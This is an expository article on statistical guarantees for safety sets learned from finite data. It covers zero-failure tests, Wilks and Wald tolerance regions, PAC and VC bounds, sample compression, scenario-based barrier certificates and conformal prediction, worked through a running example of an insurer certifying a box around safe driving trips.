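# Probabilistic guarantees for safety sets estimated from finite behavioural data

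## What it means to certify a safety set from samples

A safety set is a region of permitted behaviour, such as the speeds at which a car may travel, the positions a robot arm may take, or the outputs a chatbot may give. Engineers write many such regions down by hand, as limits on load or pressure, but for other kinds of behaviour nobody knows how to do this. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) give the example of a surgical robot working on deformable tissue, where "minimally invasive" is hard to express as a formula. They also note that people differ over how fast a quadcopter may fly near them. In such cases, statisticians and engineers estimate the region from records of behaviour, such as trips by careful drivers, robot runs that someone watched and stopped when they looked dangerous, or conversations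 that reviewers approved. Since the record is finite, the estimate will usually be wrong somewhere, and a regulator or operator relying on it will want to know how often.

A certificate is a proved statement that bounds how often an estimated safety set fails, given stated assumptions. Three families of methods produce certificates. PAC-style ("probably approximately correct") bounds come from statistics and learning theory. Conformal methods rank a new case against old ones by how unusual it looks. Scenario optimization, from control engineering, picks the best decision that satisfies the constraints in a sample. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) treats the last two as routes from finite samples to safety margins whose different terminology obscures their similarity. All three build on a simpler calculation, the test of a fixed set on fresh cases,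 where the main ways to misread a certificate already appear.

### A box around safe trips

Suppose a motor insurer holds records of trips that driving instructors judged safe. It reduces each trip to two numbers, the top speed and the hardest braking, and plots it as a point in a plane. It then draws a rectangle in that plane, say from 30 to 110 km/h and from 1 to 4 metres per second squared. Trips inside the rectangle pass, and a human reviews the rest. The insurer wants no more than 5% of new safe trips to fall outside, and it accepts a 1% risk of wrongly concluding from its records that the rectangle meets this limit. In symbols, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, though many authors write δ for β.

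There are two numbers because there are two sources of chance. The box's violation probability, V, is the chance that a new safe trip lands outside the box when the box is held fixed. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, define V this way for chance-constrained optimization, where constraints must hold with a stated probability. They assume that cases come from a fixed distribution, which need not be known. V is then a definite number, but nobody can observe it directly.

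The sample is also a source of chance, since a different month of records might have produced a different box. β bounds the probability of drawing a sample for which the certificate is false. Calafiore combines both bounds in one statement, written in the notation used here as P_S{V(S) ≤ ε} ≥ 1 − β, where S is the sample. A weaker guarantee bounds only the average of V over all samples. If half of all samples led to a box with V = 1% and the other half to a box with V = 9%, the average would be 5%, but half of insurers would hold a box that fails almost twice as often as allowed.

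### Ninety clean trips

The insurer fixes its box first and then collects n new safe trips, each drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose the box is bad, with V above ε. Each trip then lands inside with probability below 1 − ε, and all n do with probability below (1 − ε)^n. If n is large enough that (1 − ε)^n ≤ β, the probability that all n trips land inside a bad box is below β. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε). With the insurer's numbers, that is 4.605 / 0.0513, or 89.8, so 90 trips suffice. We can also fix n and solve for the violation probability: n trips that all land inside the box certify V ≤ 1 − β^(1/n), which is 4.99% for 90 trips.

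Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves a slightly looser version, V ≤ ln(1/β)/n, which would require 93 trips. At 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is about 3, which gives the "rule of three". After n cases without a given complication, medical statisticians report a risk of up to 3/n. The point of the rule is that observing no events does not justify a claim of zero risk, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts from a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The textbook interval, the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, fails badly here because its width is zero when the sample contains no errors, and Langford rightly calls this misleading.

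The cost grows in proportion to 1/ε:

| Limit on violation probability | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same formula for evaluating AI systems. For very rare failures, the required sample becomes impractically large. Human drivers in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more often, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality, according to the RAND Corporation analysis described in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

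The 1% in the insurer's certificate describes the procedure, under which fewer than one bad box in a hundred would survive 90 trips. The probability that this particular box is good also depends on how likely a bad box was to begin with, so it need not be 99%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean record should shift those prior odds. A record of n clean trials multiplies the odds of a higher rate p₁ against a lower rate p₀ by ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^n. Ninety clean trips shift the odds between 5% and 2.5% about tenfold toward the lower figure. For 0.1% against 0.05%, 520 clean test prompts multiply the odds by only 0.77, which is close to no evidence.

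The derivation also requires that the insurer commit to the box before it sees the test trips. If it instead drew the smallest rectangle around those 90 trips, there would be zero violations whatever the true V. Bounds for sets fitted to the same data exist, but they require more trips. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) chooses a threshold after the test so that every critical case passes, and acknowledges that this can make the reliability figure optimistic. The insurer also cannot excuse a single stray trip after the fact. It can allow for one in advance, but by the binomial formula this raises the requirement from 90 trips to 130.

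### Independent and exchangeable cases

Multiplying the probabilities together required the trips to be independent, meaning that the outcome of one trip gives no information about the next. Langford calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, and gives weather forecasting as an example where it roughly holds if the days are far apart.

Some certificates require only that cases be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite list. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a small example that is neither. Two binary outcomes take the values (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0)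 with probability 3/8 each. The outcomes are exchangeable because swapping them leaves these probabilities unchanged, but they are dependent, since a 0 in first place raises the chance of a 1 in second place from one half to three quarters. The multiplication step therefore fails for data like these. A ranking argument still works because a new case is equally likely to take any position in the order of all n + 1 cases, and conformal methods use only that fact to set their thresholds.

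Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, show what the weaker assumption makes possible. They built a system that warns a driver when another car is about to come too close. They wanted it to miss at most 5% of dangerous situations after tuning on about 30 of them. A held-out test of 30 situations cannot establish that, because even a system with a true miss rate of 5% catches all 30 with probability 0.95^30, or 21%. Their conformal guarantee holds with so few cases because it bounds the chance of a miss averaged over samples.

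The guarantee also holds when test data are correlated. Several snippets from one traffic scene depend on each other, but each on its own is exchangeable with training snippets from separate scenes. The guarantee doesn't address whether misses cluster, which matters a good deal to a company with a large fleet but little to a driver who will meet one dangerous situation in a lifetime. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between failures in two real driving datasets.

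### Safe trips inside, unsafe trips outside

The insurer's 90 trips were all safe, so its certificate is a coverage guarantee: at most 5% of new safe trips will fall outside the box and raise a false alarm. The calculation used no data on unsafe trips, which can also fall inside the box. For example, a driver who runs a red light at 50 km/h and brakes gently at the next junction lands well inside it. If 20 of 1,000 trips are unsafe, a box with exactly 95% coverage passes 931 of the 980 safe trips and anywhere from 0 to 20 of the unsafe ones, and the record of safe trips cannot narrow that range. Even a box that admitted every speed and braking force would always pass the 90-trip test.

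Soundness is the converse guarantee that everything inside the estimated set is safe, exactly or up to a stated margin. Data on unsafe behaviour bring a certificate closer to soundness. If the insurer had 90 independent unsafe trips and all of them fell outside its fixed box, the same algebra would cap the miss rate, the share of unsafe trips that pass, at 5%. Feldman and colleagues use data of this kind. A human watches a robot's runs and stops any that become unsafe, and the method then marks out a region that contains a chosen fraction of future error states. However, unsafe cases are scarce and expensive to collect, so most behavioural records contain very few.

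An alarm that always sounds also has a low miss rate, so the useful figure is the false-alarm rate at a given miss rate. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues studied software that estimates the age of shoppers buying restricted goods. They set the threshold just above the highest age estimate for any under-18 in the test set, then measured the share of adults who got through without a manual check. In simulations with 60, 600 and 1,500 under-age cases, the share was 82%, 71% and 77%. It was lowest with 600 cases because one minor's unusually high simulated age estimate pushed the threshold to 26.9 years.

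A cap on the miss rate still doesn't establish soundness, because the miss rate is an average over the kinds of unsafe trip in the sample. Coverage is also an average and can hide large differences between conditions. If one trip in ten takes place on ice, a box with an overall violation probability of 5% may reject no safe trips on dry roads but half of the safe trips on ice. A claim about every point of the set is even harder to support. If one trip in 10,000 enters a small unsafe pocket inside the box, a sample of 90 trips will miss the pocket with probability 99%, and a larger sample only reduces the size of the pocket that can go unnoticed.

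Guarantees that cover every point in a set therefore rely on assumptions about structure. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the demonstrator's cost function and the system's dynamics are known. Any trajectory with a lower cost than the demonstrated one must then violate a constraint, since the demonstrator would otherwise have taken it. The method uses these comparisons to identify some states as guaranteed unsafe. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), a state counts as guaranteed safe only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations marks it safe. This guarantee is sound for every such state as long as the true constraint belongs to the assumed family and the demonstrators were close to optimal.

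Sometimes the every-point claim is an assumption about the data. *DexDICE* (2026), a method for learning a policy from recorded demonstrations, assumes "pointwise soundness", meaning that every state and action in the demonstrations labelled safe is in fact safe. The demonstrations need not cover the whole safe region. Without pointwise soundness, the method guarantees only agreement with the demonstrations, and a mislabelled demonstration would make an unsafe action look permitted.

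### What counts as one case

The n in the formula counts independent draws, and the same record can be divided into single states, whole trajectories, conversations or policies. Feldman and colleagues keep only the state at which the human stopped each unsafe run, so their guarantee holds per run. For chatbots, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends computing error intervals by resampling whole sessions, because the turns of a conversation depend on each other.

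Suppose the insurer's logger stores speed and braking once a second, and the insurer collects 10,000 rows from 20 drivers, 500 rows (about eight minutes) each. Every row lies inside the box. With n = 10,000, the formula gives a violation probability of at most 0.046%. The data don't support that bound, because a cautious driver is cautious in all 500 rows, so the rows aren't independent. The sample contains only 20 people, and with n = 20 the certified statement is that at most 20.6% of drivers would leave the box during such a stretch.

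The 10,000 rows from 20 drivers carry as much information as somewhere between 20 and 10,000 independent cases. Survey statisticians estimate this number by dividing the row count by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rows per driver and ρ is the correlation between two rows from the same driver. The 10,000 rows are equivalent to about 196 independent ones at ρ = 0.1, and about 40 at ρ = 0.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same adjustment for language model tests whose questions come in groups, and at perfect correlation each group counts as one observation. These corrections are for averages, so using an effective sample size in the zero-violation formula is a rule of thumb, and counting each driver as one observation is a cruder but safe alternative.

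Real driving data contain many records from few drivers. *Statistical Characteristics of Driver Acceleration Behavior and Its Probability Model* (2019) describes a Chinese field test that recorded 123,558,489 data points from 32 drivers. Zhang, Albert and Simons-Morton (2012), in *Marginal analysis of longitudinal count data in long sequences*, had more than 68,000 trips by 42 newly licensed teenagers. They also simulated 40 drivers with 1,500 trips each and estimated the effect of a trait that differs between drivers, such as sex. When the analysis ignored the grouping of trips by driver, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it in 11% to 17% of runs.

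The right unit also depends on whom the certificate is for. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) separates predictions for a new subject from predictions for a subject already in the data. For a known driver, the sample can be that driver's own past trips. A new driver's trip is not exchangeable with a pool that holds many trips per person, and in this case the number of drivers limits what anyone can certify. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) notes that study designers can often choose between many groups with few measurements and few groups with many. For the insurer's purpose, one trip from each of 90 randomly chosen drivers is more useful than 500 rows from each of 20. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the intermediate case, where a few of the new driver's trips are already on file.

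A certificate on recorded behaviour may not guarantee that a policy trained on that behaviour is safe. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects training data for a control policy and certifies that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe. On Swimmer, a simulated control task, 14.5% of the selection was unsafe, within the limit, but the policy that imitated it had a safety cost of 58.9, above its budget of 20. Swimmer was the only task in the benchmark where the certificate held but the policy exceeded its budget.

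## Tolerance regions and PAC learning, 1941 to the 1990s

The insurer needs 90 clean trips to certify a box that it fixed in advance. Usually, though, it has no such box and would draw one around the safe trips it already has. A clean record on those trips then proves nothing by itself. Statisticians solved the one-dimensional version of this problem in 1941, and learning theorists solved a much more general version in the 1970s and 1980s.

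### Between the extremes of a sample

According to the encyclopedia entry *Wilks, S. S*, the statistician Samuel Wilks invented tolerance limits after Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control, asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* summarizes Wilks's equation, which gives the sample size needed for the smallest and largest sampled values to enclose, with a specified probability, a desired share of any continuous population.

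The derivation for top speed alone starts by replacing each trip's speed with the share of safe trips that are slower. These shares are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of speeds, so the result needs no assumption about that distribution's shape. The n shares divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps. By symmetry, the gaps all have the same distribution, so each has an average length of 1/(n + 1). The range from the slowest to the fastest of the n trips leaves out the two end gaps, so on average it covers (n − 1)/(n + 1) of safe trips.

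The same symmetry gives a statement with confidence. The two end gaps together have the same distribution as the two lowest gaps together, and the two lowest gaps exceed ε exactly when at most one of the n values lies below ε. So the probability that the range leaves out more than ε is

P(V > ε) = (1 − ε)^n + nε(1 − ε)^(n−1).

With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this requires 130 trips. The insurer needs the same number for a fixed box when it allows one stray trip, because the two formulas are identical.

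Proschan distinguishes tolerance intervals that cover a given share of the population on average from those that cover it with a stated confidence. The range of values observed in a sample of 39 safe trips covers 95% of all safe trips on average, but in 41% of such samples it covers less than 95%.

In *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, Murphy (1948) charted the general case, in which the region leaves out m gaps (called blocks) instead of two. The formula then adds up the probabilities that exactly 0, 1, …, m − 1 values fall below ε. Abraham Wald had shown in 1943 that blocks can also be defined in two dimensions. The insurer sets aside its slowest and fastest trips and takes the gentlest and hardest braking among the rest. The resulting rectangle leaves out four blocks, and with the insurer's ε and β it needs 198 trips. The smallest box around all the trips contains Wald's rectangle, so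 198 trips are enough for that box too. Researchers in scenario optimization later derived the same number by a different method.

Wald's rectangle depends on an arbitrary choice of which variable to start with, and starting with braking would give a slightly different rectangle. Li and Liu (2008), in *Multivariate Spacings Based on Data Depth*, instead order the points by depth, a measure of how central each point is in the data. Their gaps are the regions between successive depth values, so the tolerance region takes its shape from the data rather than the axes.

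### Uniform convergence and the realizable bound

Order statistics give guarantees for regions built by a fixed procedure. If the insurer may choose any box after looking at the data, it needs a guarantee that holds for all boxes at once. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved such guarantees, known as uniform convergence theorems, around 1970.

There are infinitely many boxes, so adding up a failure probability for each one gives no useful bound. But many boxes contain exactly the same recorded trips and so have the same record. A set of 90 trips has about 10^27 subsets, and boxes can pick out at most 2.7 million of them. This limit depends on the VC dimension. *A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization* (Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek, 2023) defines it as the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in all possible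 ways. For boxes in the plane it is four. If four trips form a diamond, boxes can pick out all 16 subsets. With five trips, any box that contains the slowest, the fastest, the gentlest-braking and the hardest-braking also contains the fifth.

The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of N trips. A bad box with no violations in the first sample would usually have at least εN/2 in the second. The trips are paired across the two samples, and a coin toss for each pair determines whether its trips swap places. The chance that all the violations end up in the second sample is at most 2^(−εN/2). The number of subsets that boxes can pick out of 2N trips grows only like N^4, so multiplying that number by this chance gives a bound that still shrinks almost exponentially as N grows.

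In 1984 Leslie Valiant put such statements into a theory of computation. A class of sets is PAC learnable if an algorithm can take a reasonable number of examples, run in a reasonable time, and return a set that is probably (with probability at least 1 − β) approximately (up to error ε) correct, whatever the distribution of the examples. One modern version of the sample size appears in Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*:

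N ≥ (5/ε) (ln(4/β) + d ln(40/ε)).

Here N is the number of independent cases, d is the VC dimension, and ε and β are as before. With this many cases, every set in the class that has no violations on the sample has a violation probability of at most ε. The bound is for the realizable case, where some set in the class makes no errors at all. Without that assumption (the agnostic case), general bounds need a sample that grows roughly with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

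For the insurer's box, d = 4 and the formula gives 3,273 trips. This is more than 16 times the 198 trips needed using order statistics, because the formula holds for any class with VC dimension 4 and any way of choosing a set from it.

### The tightest rectangle

A standard textbook proof does better by using the shape of the box. Assume the truly safe region is a rectangle R, and let B be the smallest rectangle containing N safe trips. B lies inside R, so a new safe trip can fall outside B only in the margin between B and R.

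Draw a strip along the inside of each edge of R, just wide enough that a new safe trip lands in it with probability ε/4. If the sample has at least one trip in every strip, then B reaches into all four strips. The margin lies within them, and its probability is at most 4 × ε/4 = ε. So B can be bad only if the sample misses a strip entirely. For one strip, that has probability (1 − ε/4)^N, and for any of the four it has probability at most 4(1 − ε/4)^N, which is below 4e^(−εN/4). Setting this equal to β gives

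N ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/β).

With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this is 80 × 5.99, or 480 trips. The proof is loose in two places. It adds the probabilities of missing each of the four strips, as if a sample could never miss two at once, and it requires the error on each side of the box to be at most ε/4, even when smaller errors on the other sides would keep the total within ε.

The assumption that the truly safe region is a rectangle matters for soundness but not for coverage. For coverage, the insurer can let R be the whole range of speeds and braking forces that its logger can record, and the strips work as before.

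### When safe examples are enough

If R is a rectangle, every point of B is safe. B is the smallest rectangle that contains all the recorded trips, and R contains them too, so B lies inside R. This soundness follows from the assumption about R's shape and doesn't depend on ε or β. It holds after two trips as well as after 480, but more trips improve the coverage, and after only two the box would be too small to be useful.

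Now suppose that hard braking is safe only at low speed. If both quantities are scaled from 0 to 1 and a trip is safe when they add up to less than 1, the safe region is a triangle. Some careful drivers go fast and brake gently, while others go slowly and brake hard, so the smallest box around all their trips grows toward the full square, half of which is unsafe. New safe trips almost never fall outside the box, so the coverage guarantee still holds, and the insurer could not detect the problem from the record of safe trips. A single unsafe trip that the instructors passed by mistake can also ruin soundness by stretching the box.

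Valiant's original definition already required the learner's output to accept nearly all positive cases and never accept a negative one. The learner could draw positive examples. In 1987 Balas Natarajan worked out which families of Boolean functions are learnable in this one-sided way from a reasonable number of positive examples. The family must have limited dimension and be closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two members is also a member. Every set of positive examples then has a smallest member containing it, which the learner can safely return.

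Rectangles pass this test because the overlap of two rectangles is also a rectangle, but half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, fail it. If the insurer knows only that the safe region is some half-plane, it can soundly accept only the points that lie in every half-plane containing its sample. These points form the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the sample (work on demonstrated policies also uses hulls). If the safe trips lie on a circle, the hull of any finite sample misses practically every new trip, and the violation probability stays at 100% however many trips the insurer collects. Half-planes have a VC dimension of only three and are easy to learn from a mixture of safe and unsafe trips, so the difficulty comes entirely from the lack of unsafe examples.

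### Sample compression

In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a way to derive certificates without the VC dimension. The smallest box around 500 trips touches at most four of them. Those four are enough to redraw the box without the other 496, and in this sense they compress the sample.

The discarded trips can then serve as a test set. Choose any four positions in the list of N trips, before looking at the data, and draw the box around the trips in those positions. The other N − 4 trips played no part in drawing it, so if the box is bad, all of them land inside with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−4). The insurer doesn't know in advance which four trips will matter, so it has to add up this probability over every possible choice:

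P(V > ε) ≤ C(N, 4) (1 − ε)^(N−4),

where C(N, 4) is the number of ways to choose four trips out of N. With the usual ε and β, this gives 520 trips. If the size of the compressed set also depends on the data, the version that Rocchetta and colleagues quote allows for that with an extra term of ln N.

All of these results can certify the same box, at very different prices:

| Route to V ≤ 5% at 99% confidence | Safe trips needed |
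|---|---|
| Box fixed before the test | 90 |
| Order statistics, four blocks | 198 |
| Tightest-rectangle proof | 480 |
| Sample compression, four trips | 520 |
| General VC bound, d = 4 | 3,273 |

Only the increase from 90 to 198 comes from fitting the box to the data. The rest is slack in the proofs. Compression does worse than the rectangle proof here, but it lets the insurer count the decisive cases after the fact, an advantage that later methods exploit. If a complicated set depends on only a few cases, its certificate is tighter than its number of parameters would suggest. In scenario optimization, these cases are called support constraints.

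### The bounds on real data

Rocchetta and colleagues compared the approaches on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of points with as wide a margin as possible. They trained 5,000 linear classifiers on random subsets of 13 datasets, including forged banknotes, spam and handwritten digits. The subsets had 18 to 2,000 cases, and β was 0.01.

Many of the bounds were uninformative because they allowed an error rate of 100% or more. This was true of the VC bound in 41% of the experiments, the compression bound in 87%, and a bound based on the width of the margin in 98%. The scenario bounds were tighter in about 71% of the experiments and did best when the classifier was accurate. For classifiers with error rates above roughly 20%, the older bounds could be tighter. The complexity-based bounds also did better on average when the training procedure put a low penalty on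 errors.

This is good evidence for the scenario formulas but weaker evidence for scenario theory as a separate idea, because the compression and scenario bounds take the same input. That input is the number of support vectors, the training cases that fix the boundary. The gap between the bounds comes from the algebra of the compression formula, which allows for every subset of training cases that might have fixed the boundary. When the classifier makes training errors, the formula also adds a square-root term that shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

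### PAC safety for stochastic systems

So far, each case has been a single point, but a robot or vehicle moves through a sequence of states, and a small chance of leaving the safe region at each step adds up. Wu and colleagues study systems whose next state depends on the current state and a random disturbance. They know the equations of motion but don't know the distribution of the disturbances and have only a sample of them.

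Wu and colleagues search for a barrier function, a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe region. If h also satisfies h(next state) ≥ γh(current state), for some fixed γ between 0 and 1, then a system that starts in the set where h is positive stays in it, so this set is the estimated safety set. They require the inequality only for the sampled disturbances, whereas a worst-case method requires it for every possible disturbance. They then bound the probability that a new disturbance violates it.

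They do this in two ways. The VC route uses the realizable bound given earlier. The scenario route applies when h is linear in its m coefficients, and needs only (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m) samples. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, derive similar formulas for systems whose equations are unknown too. The scenario figures in the last two rows below are the sample sizes from their experiments, and the other figures follow from the formulas:

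| Problem | VC route | Scenario route |
|---|---|---|
| Known equations, 15 coefficients, ε = 10%, β = 0.1% | 4,909 | 439 |
| Known equations, 15 coefficients, ε = 1%, β = 0.1% | 66,353 | 4,382 |
| Unknown equations, two-dimensional system | 127,208 | 15,053 |
| Unknown equations, seven-dimensional system | 2,527,933 | 114,253 |

When the equations are known, the scenario approach also gives a stronger guarantee. The VC guarantee applies to one state at a time. For any state chosen in advance, with confidence 1 − β, the next step is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Different samples may mislead about different states, so any given sample could be misleading about some of them. Under the scenario guarantee, with confidence 1 − β, the bound holds for all states in the set at once. This is because each sampled disturbance imposes the inequality at every state, so a new disturbance counts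 as a violation if it breaks the inequality at any state.

A moving system needs this stronger version because nobody knows in advance which states it will visit. It lets Wu and colleagues multiply the one-step probabilities and certify that the system stays in the set for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. In one example, with ε = 1%, they certify five safe steps with probability at least 95.1% from a set that fills 65% of the safe region. The worst-case method certified a set that fills only 45%, but its guarantee holds for every disturbance and for all time. For a jet engine model, the sampled method returned an empty set even at ε = 99%, so they used a different kind of barrier function that certifies only one step.

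The guarantee for unknown equations is weaker. In the experiments, it covers at least 95% of the states in the safe region, measured by volume, and from those states the next step is safe with probability at least 95%. Wu and colleagues derive this by bounding the violation probability over random states and disturbances together by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If more than 5% of states had a risk above 5%, the overall risk would exceed that bound. They propose reapplying the certificate at each step while the system runs, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee safety for every trajectory. Volume is also a poor guide to where a system spends its time, so the guarantee doesn't protect a vehicle that keeps returning to the uncertified 5% of states.

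Even the stronger guarantee eventually becomes uninformative, because (1 − ε)^k tends to zero. At ε = 3%, it falls below 5% after 100 steps. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, avoid this by combining data with a worst-case calculation. They first use the system's equations and the known range of disturbances, but no samples, to compute an inner set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. They then use the scenario route to certify that the system reaches this set within K steps without leaving the safe region on the way. Once inside, the system stays safe, so the probability of safety for all time is at least (1 − ε)^K.

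In their first example, the inner set fills 10% of the safe region and the certified set 87%. For one starting state outside the inner set, they certify a 94% chance of staying safe forever. States at the edge of the certified set get weaker bounds, since they may need more steps. They also prove that if no such inner set exists, the system eventually leaves the safe region with probability 1 from every starting state. That result assumes that the equations are known and continuous, and that disturbances can occur anywhere in their known range but never outside it.

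## Conformal prediction, from 1999

Wilks's and Wald's tolerance regions are intervals and rectangles in measured quantities such as speed and braking. Conformal prediction applies the same kind of counting to a single number that a model computes for each case, so it works with models of any complexity. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik and a 1999 paper by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders. The original method refits the model for every candidate value of a new case, which is often too slow. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and others introduced split conformal prediction, which fits the model once, on part of the data, and uses the rest only to set a threshold.

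### The rank of a new score

Suppose the insurer fits a model to an old batch of safe trips and uses it to give every trip a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual the trip is. The score might be the distance from the average trip or the output of a neural network. The insurer then scores another 198 safe trips, its calibration data, and takes the 190th smallest score as its threshold. The safety set contains every trip that scores at or below the threshold.

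A new safe trip brings the number of scores to 199. If the scores are exchangeable and no two are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 199. The trip passes exactly when its score is among the lowest 190, which has probability 190/199, or 95.5%. In general, if α is the permitted failure rate and there are n calibration scores, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For α = 0.05 and n = 198, this is 189.05, which rounds up to 190. An α of 0.05 requires at least 19 calibration trips, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the largest score.

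A score from a poor model gives the same coverage as one from a good model, but the resulting set includes many more strange trips. The argument assumes exchangeability, which can fail when conditions change or when someone searches for cases with low scores. Researchers have developed weighted, adaptive and worst-case versions of the method for those situations.

### Lucky and unlucky calibration samples

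The 95.5% guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over calibration samples as well as new trips, so a particular insurer's set may cover less than 95.5% of new trips.

To find out how much less, we replace each score with the share of all safe trips that score lower. As with the speeds in the derivation of tolerance limits, these shares are uniform between 0 and 1 if the trips are independent and the scores continuous. The coverage of the insurer's set is the 190th smallest of 198 such shares, so it has a Beta distribution with parameters 190 and 9, the numbers of gaps below and above it. Its mean is 190/199, as before, and its standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points.

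The 190th smallest share is below 0.95 exactly when at most 8 of the 198 shares are above 0.95. In general, if the threshold is the k-th smallest score,

P(coverage < 1 − ε) = Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to n − k.

For the insurer's threshold this comes to 34%, so about a third of insurers following the same procedure would have a set that covers less than 95% of safe trips. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the lower tail describes how often a calibration sample leads to low coverage.

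A higher threshold reduces this risk:

| Threshold, out of 198 scores | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 190th smallest | 95.5% | 34% |
| 193rd smallest | 97.0% | 6.6% |
| 195th smallest | 98.0% | 0.98% |
| Largest | 99.5% | 0.004% |

The 195th smallest score therefore gives 95% coverage with 99% confidence. The sum behind that entry runs from 0 to 3, as it does for Wald's rectangle with four blocks, and scenario optimization gives the same figures. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that the binomial condition is exact for continuous scores and showed how it follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions.

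If the insurer uses the largest score as its threshold, the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)^n, and 90 trips are enough. This is the same number as for a box fixed in advance, because the score already determines everything about the set except its size.

The calibration-conditional guarantee needs independent cases, not just exchangeable ones. It can also fail for the original, slower method. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which coverage is zero in roughly a fraction α of large samples. With α = 0.05, about one user in 20 would get a set that excludes every new case, though average coverage across users would still be 95%. The score is contrived, and ordinary scores may behave well, but the marginal guarantee alone doesn't rule out such failures.

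### Calibrating on safe or unsafe cases

As with a fixed box, calibrating on safe trips bounds the false-alarm rate and calibrating on unsafe trips bounds the missed-hazard rate, because a new trip is exchangeable only with trips of the same kind, safe or unsafe.

Luo and colleagues use unsafe cases to calibrate their driver-warning system. Their software predicts where nearby cars will go and computes a safety score from the prediction, such as the distance to the nearest car. They collect M situations that turned out to be dangerous and sort them by predicted safety score. The system warns the driver unless a new situation has a safer score than nearly all of them. A new dangerous situation is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the order, so the chance of missing it is at most ε + 1/(M + 1), where ε is the algorithm's setting. To limit the miss rate to 5%, they set ε to 0.05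 − 1/(M + 1), which is positive only with more than 19 dangerous situations. They recommend about 30 to keep false alarms low.

A better prediction model doesn't help if the data contain too few dangerous situations. Luo and colleagues prove that any warning rule based only on the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + M)ε, where M is the number of dangerous situations in the data and ε is the limit on the miss rate. With nine dangerous situations and a 5% limit on misses, at least half of all safe situations would set off the alarm.

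The first test used 952 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, with 50 to 70 dangerous situations for calibration. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the bound, and the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%. A second test applied the method to a robot gripper, to warn when it was about to fail to pick up an object. At a 5% limit, the system missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful picks. When random numbers replaced the safety score, the miss rate still stayed within the bound, but the false-alarm rate rose above 90%.

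For ε = 5% and β = 1%, the Beta calculation shows that a guarantee with stated confidence requires 90 dangerous situations if the threshold is set so that the system catches all of them. This is between four and five times as many as the marginal guarantee requires, assuming that the situations are independent. Luo and colleagues argue that the difference is much larger, because the number required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. They overstate it because they use Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is loose for rare events and gives 921 situations for the same ε and β.

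Calibrating separately on each class can control both kinds of error. Vovk demonstrated this on 4,601 email messages, some of them spam, with 999 set aside for calibration. For each message, the method returns every label that the data do not rule out, and an error means that the true label is missing. With one threshold for all messages and a 5% limit, the error rate averaged over eight runs was 5.75% overall, 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam. With separate thresholds, the rates were 5.1% for legitimate email and 5.2% for spam. About 1% of messages then received both labels because the data ruled out neither.

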